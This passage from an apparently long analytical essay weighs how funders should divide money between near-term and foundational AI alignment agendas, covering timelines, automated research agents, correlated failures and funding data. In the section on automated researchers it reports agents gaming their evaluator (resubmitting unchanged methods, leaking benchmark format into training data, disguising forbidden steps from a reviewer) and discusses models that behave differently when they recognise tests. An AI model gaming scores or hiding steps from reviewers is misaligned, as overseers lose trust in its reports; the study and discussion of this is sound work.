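His shorter-range forecasts have done badly. He hoped that by mid-2022 he could demonstrate efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, which engineers would then apply to interpretability. He also expected alignment to become a field with shared questions and tools within about five years, by the end of 2026. The mathematics has advanced, but interpretability researchers were still arguing about their basic goals last December, and no published risk assessment described here uses a tool from his theory.

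Wentworth thought timelines hardly mattered until AGI was 18 to 24 months away, at which point he would switch to building the best system he could from what he understood. In August, Kokotajlo forecast that the automated coder was about 21 months away. Someone who accepted that forecast and treated the automated coder as the start of the dangerous period would have to switch now, but on Ord's dates that would be about a decade too early.

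### Agendas that changed course

MIRI had worked on the theory of agents for longer than anyone else. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third, because its leaders thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year it parted with its agent foundations researchers. MIRI wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI so that research would have time to catch up. It had not shifted its preference to methods for current models, which it expects to fail.

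This should lower a funder's estimate of *r*, the chance that results are ready in time, for agent foundations in general. But *The Plan* had already criticised MIRI for asking slightly the wrong questions. Wentworth thought its researchers had concentrated on designs for AI with provable guarantees, when they could have learned more from existing agents, including bacteria and markets. If he was right, MIRI's poor results are weaker evidence against his own approach.

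The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, changed for almost the opposite reason. It aimed to build AI whose actions come with a mathematical guarantee, checked against a model of the part of the world they affect. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning effort because general-purpose models were improving so fast that training special ones looked less worthwhile. It shifted more of the programme to mathematical tools that general-purpose models could use. Rapid progress in AI removed part of this foundational agenda's work and could make the rest useful sooner.

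Transformer reports that in January 2026 the programme's director, David Dalrymple, also cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. People who work on long-term agendas can therefore change course because they have become either more or less hopeful, and a funder would learn very little from the change alone.

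### What an unfinished agenda is worth

In the earlier formula, a foundational agenda is either ready or not ready. But if the deadline arrived halfway through, some agendas would already have produced something useful, while others would have produced almost nothing.

| Agenda | What it might hand over early | What needs the finished method |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Tests for models that avoid exploring; better procedures for human judges | A limit on the error rate of a system people can't check |
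| Heuristic arguments | Estimates of rare failures in small networks | Estimates for a frontier model that might hide a trigger |
| Scientist AI | A guardrail adapted from an existing model | A capable adviser with no aims of its own |
| Agent foundations | Interpretability tools based on abstraction | A way to find any agent in a network and what it wants |

Counting partial results considerably lowers the benefit that the foundational agenda needs. Suppose that whenever the agenda in the invented example isn't ready, there is a 50% chance that it has produced partial results worth a fifth of the full benefit, and that these last as well as the finished theory would. The agenda then needs a benefit 1.1 times that of the near-term one under equal leverage, down from 1.3, and 2.4 times under Levin's weights, down from 4.0. The effect is larger under Levin's weights because they put most of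 the value before 2029, when the finished theory is almost certain not to be ready.

Partial results are easy to promise, so a funder should check whether earlier promises were kept. Wentworth said in 2021 that if AGI were two years away, he would spend a few months on his algorithms and then apply them to interpretability. That is the right kind of answer, but five years later the tool isn't in use. ARC's attempt to beat random testing is easier to judge, because outsiders can run the same comparison.

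Debate falls between the two types. Its safety case works only if four claims all hold, and if each independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold would be 24%. Yet a method that detects models avoiding exploration would be useful in almost any kind of reinforcement learning, even if debate failed. MIRI's older work on AI that proves things about its own successors had no such by-product. An incomplete proof that a system will keep its goals when it rewrites itself gives a developer no assurance. A funder should therefore back work like that only if the benefit is very large and the researchers can explain why they expect to finish.

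## Leaving research to AI systems

The lead times given so far assume that people do the research. AI systems could do more and more of it, which would shorten every lead time and might allow agendas that look far too slow today to finish in time. A funder therefore also has to decide which work to pay people to do now and which to leave until AI can do it.

How much time AI saves depends on whether it adds more researchers or faster ones. The agenda in the earlier example has six years of sequential steps and 60 researcher-years of divisible work, so ten people would finish it in 12 years. If AI increased capacity a hundredfold by supplying the equivalent of a thousand researchers working at human speed, the agenda would still take just over six years. If it supplied the same capacity as a hundred researchers who each worked ten times as fast, the agenda would take about eight months. The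 second estimate is optimistic for experimental work, because an AI agent has to wait for a training run to finish just as a person does.

### The argument for postponing

In early 2026, several researchers in AI strategy (the study of how society should handle advanced AI) argued that people should put off every question that can wait. There are far more open questions than people can answer now, and AI will eventually multiply the capacity to answer them. The researchers guessed that this capacity would reach a hundred times today's level in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. They expected most work done before then to add little to what comes after. The exceptions are work that somebody needs earlier and work that makes AI labour arrive sooner or perform better.

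A common assumption about diminishing returns is that the value of an extra unit of work on a topic is inversely proportional to the total work the topic gets. Under this assumption, if AI will later do 100 units of work on a topic for each unit people do now, an extra unit today is worth about 1% of what it would be worth without the AI work.

They would start by assuming that research on aligning superintelligent AI can wait, and make exceptions only where there is a specific reason to do it early. They would still study the risks from misaligned systems that precede superintelligence, and ways to make AI trustworthy enough for more important jobs. They would also keep working on foundational concepts, because AI may learn to do research within an existing framework before it can devise a good new one. They recommend a small investment even in questions that seem safe to postpone, in case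 some are not.

This argument mostly supports the rule of thumb when applied to alignment. Their central guess is that the AI labour arrives around 2031, but developers can already no longer argue that their models are incapable of cyberattack, so a lot of near-term work falls under the exception for things needed earlier. Evidence about the AI systems that would do the research is an even clearer case, because a developer needs grounds for trusting them before relying on their results.

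The argument is also about strategy, which is almost entirely thinking, while some alignment work depends on things that extra thinking can't speed up. A commenter in a related discussion gave the example of research on ageing, where AI might analyse the data quickly but can't recreate decades of measurements that nobody took. Similarly, a future researcher who wants to know how misbehaviour changed between model generations will need records that developers keep today.

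### If the labour may not arrive in time

Ord, whose case for broad timelines appeared earlier, accepted the logic but not the certainty. Let *q* be the probability that AI does *m* times as much work on a topic as people would, before anyone needs the answer. If no extra work arrives otherwise, the share of its value that early work keeps is

$$v = (1-q) + \frac{q}{1+m}$$

If *m* is 100 and *q* is 50%, early work keeps about half of its value rather than 1%. If *q* is 90%, it keeps about 11%. Ord points out that a person's best project in one category is often more than twice as good as their best in another, so halving the value of early work often wouldn't change what they should do.

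He drew a similar conclusion about dividing a whole research budget. Under the same assumption about diminishing returns, a topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as an equally important topic with no such chance. One with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much, which is still considerably more than a token investment.

Ord assumed that AI labour is either overwhelming or absent, and wasn't sure how best to relax this assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI increases research labour a hundredfold, a 25% chance that it does so tenfold and a 25% chance that it adds none. Early work then keeps 28% of its value, and 25 of those 28 percentage points come from the case with no extra labour. So a funder should think much more about how likely that case is than about whether the increase would be tenfold or a hundredfold.

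One of the original proponents agreed with the arithmetic but questioned how to use it. Someone working on a topic in case AI help never comes should plan for that case and ask how much leverage people would have in it. That future looks worse, which could make work aimed at it more or less valuable. The proponent also thought probabilities above 90% were often reasonable, just as people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

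The analogy is weak for alignment because a moon landing didn't have to happen soon after people became able to think about it, whereas the progress that produces AI systems that can do research also produces the systems that need aligning. Ord still found it hard to go above 90% because outsiders may not have access to the best AI, people may need the answer earlier than expected, and AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at conceptual or philosophical work. The last possibility matters a great deal for foundational agendas, and there is now some evidence for it.

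### Unfinished theory as instructions for AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Vladimir Nesov argued against postponing such research. He argued that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda is useful because people can tell AI systems to continue it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. His argument doesn't require a significant chance of long timelines, since the theory only has to be clear enough to hand over by the time AI can work on it. He thought the argument applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability and control might be useful soon anyway.

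The postponers treat early human work as a substitute for later AI labour, but Nesov treats it as a complement. Suppose AI researchers have a 10% chance of successfully pursuing a valuable agenda in time without early theory, and a sketch of the theory raises this to 15%. The sketch is then worth 5% of the value of the finished agenda, even if it contributes much less than 1% of the total labour. Both arguments can be right about different work. Another experiment of a familiar kind is a substitute, while the first clear statement of a problem is more likely to be a complement. The postponers partly concede this point by making an exception for foundational concepts.

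Nesov's readers raised several objections. One reader argued that AI researchers will work on an agenda only if the people in charge of them choose it. If a laboratory's leaders don't respect a line of research, the preparatory work may go unused. On this view, theorists should put more effort into making their agenda credible and explaining how it would help, and delay engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering take much less effort.

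Another reader answered that laboratory leaders matter little because outsiders can buy access to nearly the best models and prompt them to do any research they like. That is true today, but a third reader pointed out that companies might stop selling their strongest models, and that if progress accelerated, a 90-day lag could leave outsiders with models as far behind as GPT-2 is behind GPT-4. This would hurt theorists less than researchers who need large experiments. The objection still lowers the value of any agenda that only its inventors find convincing.

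Others objected that the AI might not be trustworthy. A detailed research agenda offers some protection because it leaves fewer decisions to the AI, but someone still has to judge whether the results are correct. Handing over an unfinished theory is therefore much more useful if people can check the AI's work.

A sceptical commenter worried that flawed theory could do harm by entrenching bad ideas in the AI's research. The commenter also thought that short timelines probably make long-term research ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on current systems or policy. They gave no calculation for that figure, but the objection about forgone work is the most serious of the four. Nesov wants as much partial progress as possible before AI takes over the research. A funder can accept his main point and still expect most of the benefit to come early, when researchers work out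 what the problem is and why the obvious approaches fail. That would favour modest efforts on several agendas over pushing one as far as possible.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Two studies from the summer of 2026 help show what AI systems can take over from human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built teams of research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each team one known failure to reduce. The ten failures included deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

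Each team had five agents working in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their results on a forum.

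The evaluator made the score hard to cheat. It combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every one to score above zero. It also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

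For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. At about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 6.4 hours costs roughly $130, excluding the hardware that trains the models. A human idea cost up to $1,200.

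This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. A funder can still learn something from the comparison, even if it isn't fair. If machines can test 150 ideas for the price of one or two human proposals, paying people to invent fixes for well-measured failures is a poor use of money.

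The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would miss it. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

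In a smaller test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This test is closer to the case that matters, where a current model helps align its successor. But the agent was optimising for that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training, so the seven-point gap probably understates what full alignment training adds.

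#### What the study implies for Nesov's argument

Chen and colleagues also started each of 30 new runs with a human idea and compared these runs with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. For problems of this kind, where an agent with a score to improve can find a direction by itself, this result counts against Nesov's argument.

The runs are weaker evidence about human research in general, because each began with a review of the human literature. When the researchers removed that review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. The agents also stayed close to what they had read. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach from 2023. So earlier human research steered the agents, as Nesov expected.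 The worry about entrenching bad ideas is also reasonable, because agents without a score to check their work against might follow a mistaken literature just as closely.

### Automated researchers without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the same model on a different kind of task. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them, and the second was how to detect when data in tables has changed enough to make a model unreliable. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to find an answer and write a paper, plus a budget for experiments. A researcher from each original team then graded the result.

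Both researchers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the engineering had gone well. The agents searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed human help with only one software bug. They also started with ideas similar to the human researchers' own.

The agents showed poor judgement. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent had a second AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never rethought their approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

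Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the submissions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the team plans to test newer ones on more papers. The result is a reason not to count on AI for open-ended research yet, but it is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

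Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the underlying model can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. The most obvious difference is that Chen's agents received a reliable score after every attempt, but their experiments were also much shorter, and beating a one-off idea is easier than satisfying an expert reviewer at a top conference. Earlier results are still consistent with reliable scores making the difference. Anthropic had already reported that agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a task with a numerical measure of success. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

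### Which alignment work people can check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training an AI on that judgement teaches it to produce work that looks right to people, whether or not it is.

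Alignment has many such tasks. A developer can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and see what happens, so researchers run substitute tests, such as honesty evaluations, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. They also have to combine many results into an overall assessment, and they can make mistakes in doing so even if every individual result is correct.

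Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. AI systems then produce ten studies, each certain to look reassuring if the model isn't scheming and 50% likely to look reassuring if it is. If all ten look reassuring and they are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, all ten will look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40, a hundred times higher. Another thousand studies based on the same assumption would barely change this figure.

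Human researchers make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI because the agents share weights and training data, make errors that people don't expect, and produce more work than anyone can review carefully. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. They also argue that alignment can't rely on trial and error to expose such mistakes, since a wrong assessment may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The earlier reply that developers can survive their failures and learn from them becomes less plausible as AI does more of the checking.

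The distinction between work that people can check and work they can't cuts across the one between near-term and foundational agendas:

| Work | How people can check it | What people need to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known failure | Several benchmarks, including one the AI hasn't seen | Build the benchmarks and keep them valid for new models |
| Proving a stated conjecture, as in debate theory | Check the proof, by computer if possible | State the conjecture and show why it matters |
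| Estimating rare failures in small networks | Compare with extensive random testing | Find out whether success carries over to large networks |
| Deciding what an audit shows about real use | Only partly, because nobody has a natural schemer to test it on | Study cases where the truth is known |
| Choosing the basic concepts of a theory of agents | Experts disagree, sometimes for years | Turn some of the questions into ones with checkable answers |
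| Combining all the evidence into a safety case | No direct check before release | Develop better ways to oversee the judgement |

AI is likely to take over checkable tasks first, in any kind of research agenda. A funder can therefore leave many proofs and most of the search for better training methods to AI, and should be wary of three-year projects that consist mainly of such work. Early human effort is more useful for deciding what to measure. In Chen's study, agents that optimised for a single benchmark didn't find methods that generalised, so somebody had to assemble a varied set of benchmarks. The agents also couldn't work on failures that were new or too rare to have a benchmark.

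Oversight of tasks that people judge badly is harder to postpone. If AI systems start doing research before anyone can tell good work from bad on these tasks, a hundredfold increase in research could produce a hundred times as much convincing but unreliable evidence. Debate is one candidate method, though Bowkis and colleagues say existing versions don't handle results that share assumptions. They propose experiments that are possible now, such as giving non-experts a question that experts can already answer and measuring whether an oversight method helps the non-experts reach the right conclusion. This work can produce results quickly even when the theory behind it is foundational. People who favour postponing research also make an exception for anything that makes AI labour perform better, which includes this work.

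The boundary could move quickly if AI learned to judge open-ended research. In Kirgis's study, AI reviewers identified many of the faults the human experts did, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. A reviewer that weighed faults correctly could provide the score the agents lacked. But both papers in the study were bad, so it can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Giving them a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would be an easy way to find out.

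## Dividing effort between near-term and foundational work

A funder who can make only one grant needs a ranking of agendas, but one with a larger budget has to choose a set of projects, and the value of each depends on the others. The top-ranked agenda may already have all the good researchers it can use, or it may fail in the same circumstances as everything else in the budget.

### Diminishing returns

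Ranking the two invented agendas by expected value suggests giving everything to the winner. That makes sense only if the thousandth researcher on an agenda achieves as much as the first. Under Ord's assumption about diminishing returns, a field does best when it divides effort in proportion to expected value:

$$\frac{x_{\text{near}}}{x_{\text{found}}} = \frac{V_{\text{near}}}{V_{\text{found}}}$$

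Here *x* is the effort an agenda gets and *V* is its value in the earlier formula. Under equal leverage, the values were 0.344 for the near-term agenda and 0.257 for the foundational one, so they get 57% and 43% of the effort. Under Levin's weights, the split is 80% to 20%. If the foundational agenda's benefit is twice as large, its share rises to 60% under equal leverage and 33% under Levin's weights. People who disagree about leverage will disagree about the split, but each agenda gets about a fifth of the effort or more in all of these cases.

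These shares are targets for the whole field. Suppose the field spends $90 million on near-term work and $10 million on foundational work, and a new funder with $10 million thinks the right split is 80 to 20. The funder should give all of it to foundational work, which would still have just 18% of the total. So two funders with the same beliefs can reasonably fund very different work, depending on who gave first.

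The assumption overstates the value of tiny programmes, because it implies that the first hour of work on any agenda is extremely valuable. Research groups need a minimum size before they achieve much, so a foundation with $500,000 a year should probably pick one neglected agenda and fund it adequately.

### Methods that fail together

The next example is also invented. A funder supports two near-term methods, and each has a 0.5 chance of working. Both need the same assumption to be true, and the chance of that is 0.6. If the assumption holds, each method works with probability 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, independently of the other. With *k* such methods, the chance that all of them fail is

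$$0.4 + 0.6\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^k$$

With two methods, the chance that both fail is 0.417, though a funder who treated them as independent would have calculated 0.25. Adding a third method of the same kind lowers the chance that all fail only to 0.403, and adding more can never bring it below 0.4.

Suppose the funder adds a foundational agenda that doesn't need the assumption and has a 0.2 chance of arriving in time and working. The chance that everything fails drops from 0.417 to 0.333. This improvement is six times the one from the third near-term method, although the foundational agenda is much less likely to succeed than that method. The table shows how the comparison changes with the number of near-term methods already in the budget.

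| Near-term methods already funded | Chance that all fail | Gain from one more | Gain from the foundational agenda | Foundational chance at which the gains are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.100 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.014 | 0.083 | 1 in 30 |
| 3 | 0.403 | 0.002 | 0.081 | 1 in 174 |

A very short deadline can reverse the result. The foundational agenda in the earlier example had only a 0.018 chance, less than 1 in 30, of being ready and still holding for a deadline before 2029. If the deadline is certain to fall before then, the third near-term method is the better choice. A funder who isn't certain would need to be about 96% sure of a deadline before 2029 to prefer that method under equal leverage, or 80% sure under Levin's weights. These thresholds assume that the near-term figures are the same in every period and that the remaining probability is divided between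 the later periods as before.

The result also assumes that the projects cost the same. If the foundational agenda cost six times as much as the third method, the two would be equally good per dollar.

The foundational agenda reduces the risk of total failure mainly because it doesn't depend on the assumption the other methods share. If it did, adding it would lower the chance of total failure by only 0.006, less than half the reduction from the third near-term method. A near-term method with a 0.5 chance of working that relied on something else entirely would halve the chance of failure, to 0.208. Isolating a model in a secure environment roughly fits this description, because it can limit damage even when the alignment evidence is wrong. A funder should look for such methods before concluding that only foundational work offers a hedge.

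Money can also go towards making the shared assumption more likely to hold. Audits and tests of anti-scheming training both become much less informative if models behave differently when they recognise a test. If a project to reduce that problem raised the chance that the assumption holds from 0.6 to 0.65, the chance that both methods fail would drop to 0.368. That reduction is three and a half times as large as the one from the third method.

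The example also assumes that developers can tell when a method has failed. If they can't, methods that fail together create the same false confidence as automated studies that share a mistaken assumption.

### Who does the work, and what has to start early

Researchers are suited to different work. An engineer at a frontier company can test a monitor on an unreleased model. A university mathematician usually can't, but may be far better at finding a flaw in a debate protocol. Delaney thinks people at AI developers and in key government posts should concentrate on scenarios with very short timelines, and secondary-school students on those with longer ones, even if they all make the same forecast.

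How much foundational work takes away from near-term safety therefore depends on who does it. Moving an experienced auditor into agent foundations takes somebody away from an urgent job, but hiring a complexity theorist who has never worked on AI takes away almost nothing. UK AISI has tried to make such hiring easier. Its alignment team planned to write safety case sketches, find the gaps in them, and restate those gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI gave a similar reason for supporting outside researchers, saying it wanted to fund conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier laboratories.

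A funder can also hold back money and decide later. Delaney argues that it is easier to move from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse. This is true of money, which a funder can redirect in a month, but less true of people. A field that trained no theorists until 2029 would first have to find supervisors for them, and Delaney himself makes an exception for community building.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) argues that organisations also need calendar time to hire, expand and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. This argument for giving early applies to both near-term and foundational groups. Funding a small theory team to work through the early sequential steps is a fairly cheap way to keep open the option of a larger programme.

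### How researchers divide their time

The broadest public estimates come from Arb Research's third annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It sorts about 800 links from the year to November 2025 into roughly 70 agendas, and its website gives staffing estimates for individual agendas in full-time equivalents.

Arb estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting current models until their outputs improve. Most are in the teams that finish models at AI companies. This is by far the largest estimate quoted here, compared with 30 to 60 people for *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the approach Nanda's team adopted, and 2 to 20 for *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), the study of how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. That last range is too wide to show whether the weak-to-strong agenda is badly understaffed.

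These numbers are rough in other ways. Arb's researchers say they aren't specialists in most of the field and spent about two hours on each entry, although they asked 50 technical researchers to check parts of the draft. They used only public information. In describing their methods, they explain how they gathered and sorted papers but not how they estimated staff numbers. One person can also appear under several agendas, so adding up the estimates would count some people more than once.

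The review also lists papers and posts under each agenda, which gives a second rough measure of effort. Adding these up, and leaving out the separate lists for individual companies, gives 772:

| Area | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, control, monitoring and study of behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 183 | 24% |
| Theory, including agent foundations and natural abstractions | 65 | 8% |
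| Alignment of many AI systems or of AI with society | 62 | 8% |
| AI that supervises or explains AI, including debate | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction, including Scientist AI | 13 | 2% |

Foundational work makes up about 11% of the total if it means theory, safety by construction and debate, and 21% if it also includes all the work on reverse engineering and sparse autoencoders. The share therefore depends heavily on whether ambitious interpretability counts as foundational.

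Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. Arb lists only 18 outputs under iterative alignment during and after pre-training, despite the 500 people working in that area, probably because companies don't publish most of that work. A theorist may also spend three years on one paper while an evaluation team publishes six. Arb admits that its review mostly captures problems clear enough to write a paper about, so it probably misses some of the earliest foundational research. The entries also contain mistakes. A reader from AE Studio, one of the groups in the review, reported that all three outputs in its section had invented titles and that a listed critique didn't seem to exist.

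Even so, the large number of people at companies matters for a philanthropist. Companies have to make their models behave well enough to sell, so they will pay for much of the iterative work anyway. A grant for that work may replace money a company would have spent, whereas a grant for a proof about debate is unlikely to.

### What two large funders support

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000, enough to pay a small team for a year or two. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026).

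When the UK government announced the Alignment Project, Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of UK AISI, said that progress on alignment was too slow. Yet the project's research agenda deliberately favours areas it describes as underrated by the safety community, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* argues that high confidence in alignment will require formal guarantees as well as experiments. The project's organisers evidently didn't think a near deadline ruled out foundational work. In February the government expected a second round, but UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so researchers with long projects can't count on it to fund their next stage.

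Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking attributes the increase partly to shorter timelines, but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines were long. One team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others are organised by subject and hedge across possible arrival dates.

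Its recent grants include both kinds of research:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | More rigorous alignment research, led by Irving |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Expansion of work including AI control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Data and benchmarks on AI progress |
| A new institute under Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to start | Bringing leading mathematicians into AI safety |

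The grant to Resolution is the funder's largest ever for AI safety, and more than four times the first round of the Alignment Project. It is hard to classify as near-term or foundational. Irving's co-founders include Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. But Resolution is also asking whether automated research can produce results fast enough. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* appeals both to theorists who want to move quickly and to experimenters who want more rigour. If automated research works, it would shorten the lead time of foundational research. If AI turns out to be bad at conceptual work, Resolution may not have as many years as it needs.

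The same funder was more cautious about new theory in early 2025. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 areas and marked eight as favourites. Seven mostly involve experiments on language models, such as testing whether monitoring can stop models from colluding. The eighth, estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, is close to ARC's programme. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three other areas: more transparent architectures, conceptual work on risks, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It said its choices leaned towards areas its evaluators knew well, so the high bar may partly reflect how hard such proposals are to judge.

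It did give reasons to think slow fundamental research could still be finished in time. AI might take many years to reach dangerously superhuman ability, society might slow it down, or AI assistants might automate much of the research. Only the third is compatible with rapid progress, so if the deadline is short, the case for fundamental research depends heavily on AI being able to continue it.

Funding for AI safety will probably grow. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which tracks donors, expects Longview Philanthropy to go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million, though it warns that some grants may be listed under more than one donor. Arb estimates that the field grows by only about 20% a year. If funding triples while the number of researchers rises by a fifth, changing how funders divide their budgets may mostly change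 salaries and computing budgets. Coefficient Giving says it already sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Experienced researchers' time is therefore the scarce resource to divide between near-term and foundational work, and grants that bring in people from other fields deserve extra weight.

### What experts rank highest

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers invited between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 rated at least one area. About half of those who gave their background worked in universities.

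Respondents rated importance and tractability from 1 to 5. An area is important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It is tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings and called the result promise. The table shows the top four areas and three lower ones that relate to foundational work.

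| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
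| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (building stronger supervisors in stages) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.88 |

Practical evaluation and monitoring take most of the top places in the ranking, and most theory is near the bottom. But the low-ranked theory is mostly traditional machine-learning theory, such as why very large networks don't overfit their data, so its low rank is weak evidence about the value of debate or heuristic arguments.

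The survey defines tractability as progress within two years, so a project that needs six can't score well, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents considered eliciting latent knowledge more important than control of untrusted models, which made the top 15, but gave it a low tractability score. If that score had been one point higher, it would have tied for ninth place. The survey is therefore useful to someone with $10 million to spend in two years, but it doesn't show how much a funder should reserve for longer projects.

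The order within the top group is fragile too. Only three people rated the importance of the winning area, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to sixth. The ranking is also nearly two years old, but it is still useful as a warning about the rule of thumb. Most of the areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability involve security, such as access control and protection of model weights. This work is slow and expensive, and a funder who looks only for quick results would neglect it as well as foundational theory.

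### Whether the field already leans towards short deadlines

Ord suspects that it does, and the evidence fits. Companies employ hundreds of people to improve current models, experts rank evaluations and monitoring highest, and Coefficient Giving cites shorter timelines as a reason to give faster.

However, researchers who work on current models aren't necessarily betting on a short deadline. Nanda's team would want frequent tests on existing systems even if AGI were 20 years away, and someone who trains new researchers on today's models may be preparing for 2040. None of the three sources sorts projects by when their results should matter. Delaney suggested analysing how much effort goes to each timeline, and a reader of his post proposed a table of projects by period, with a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Large funders could fill in much of this table by asking applicants in which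 years their work would be most useful.

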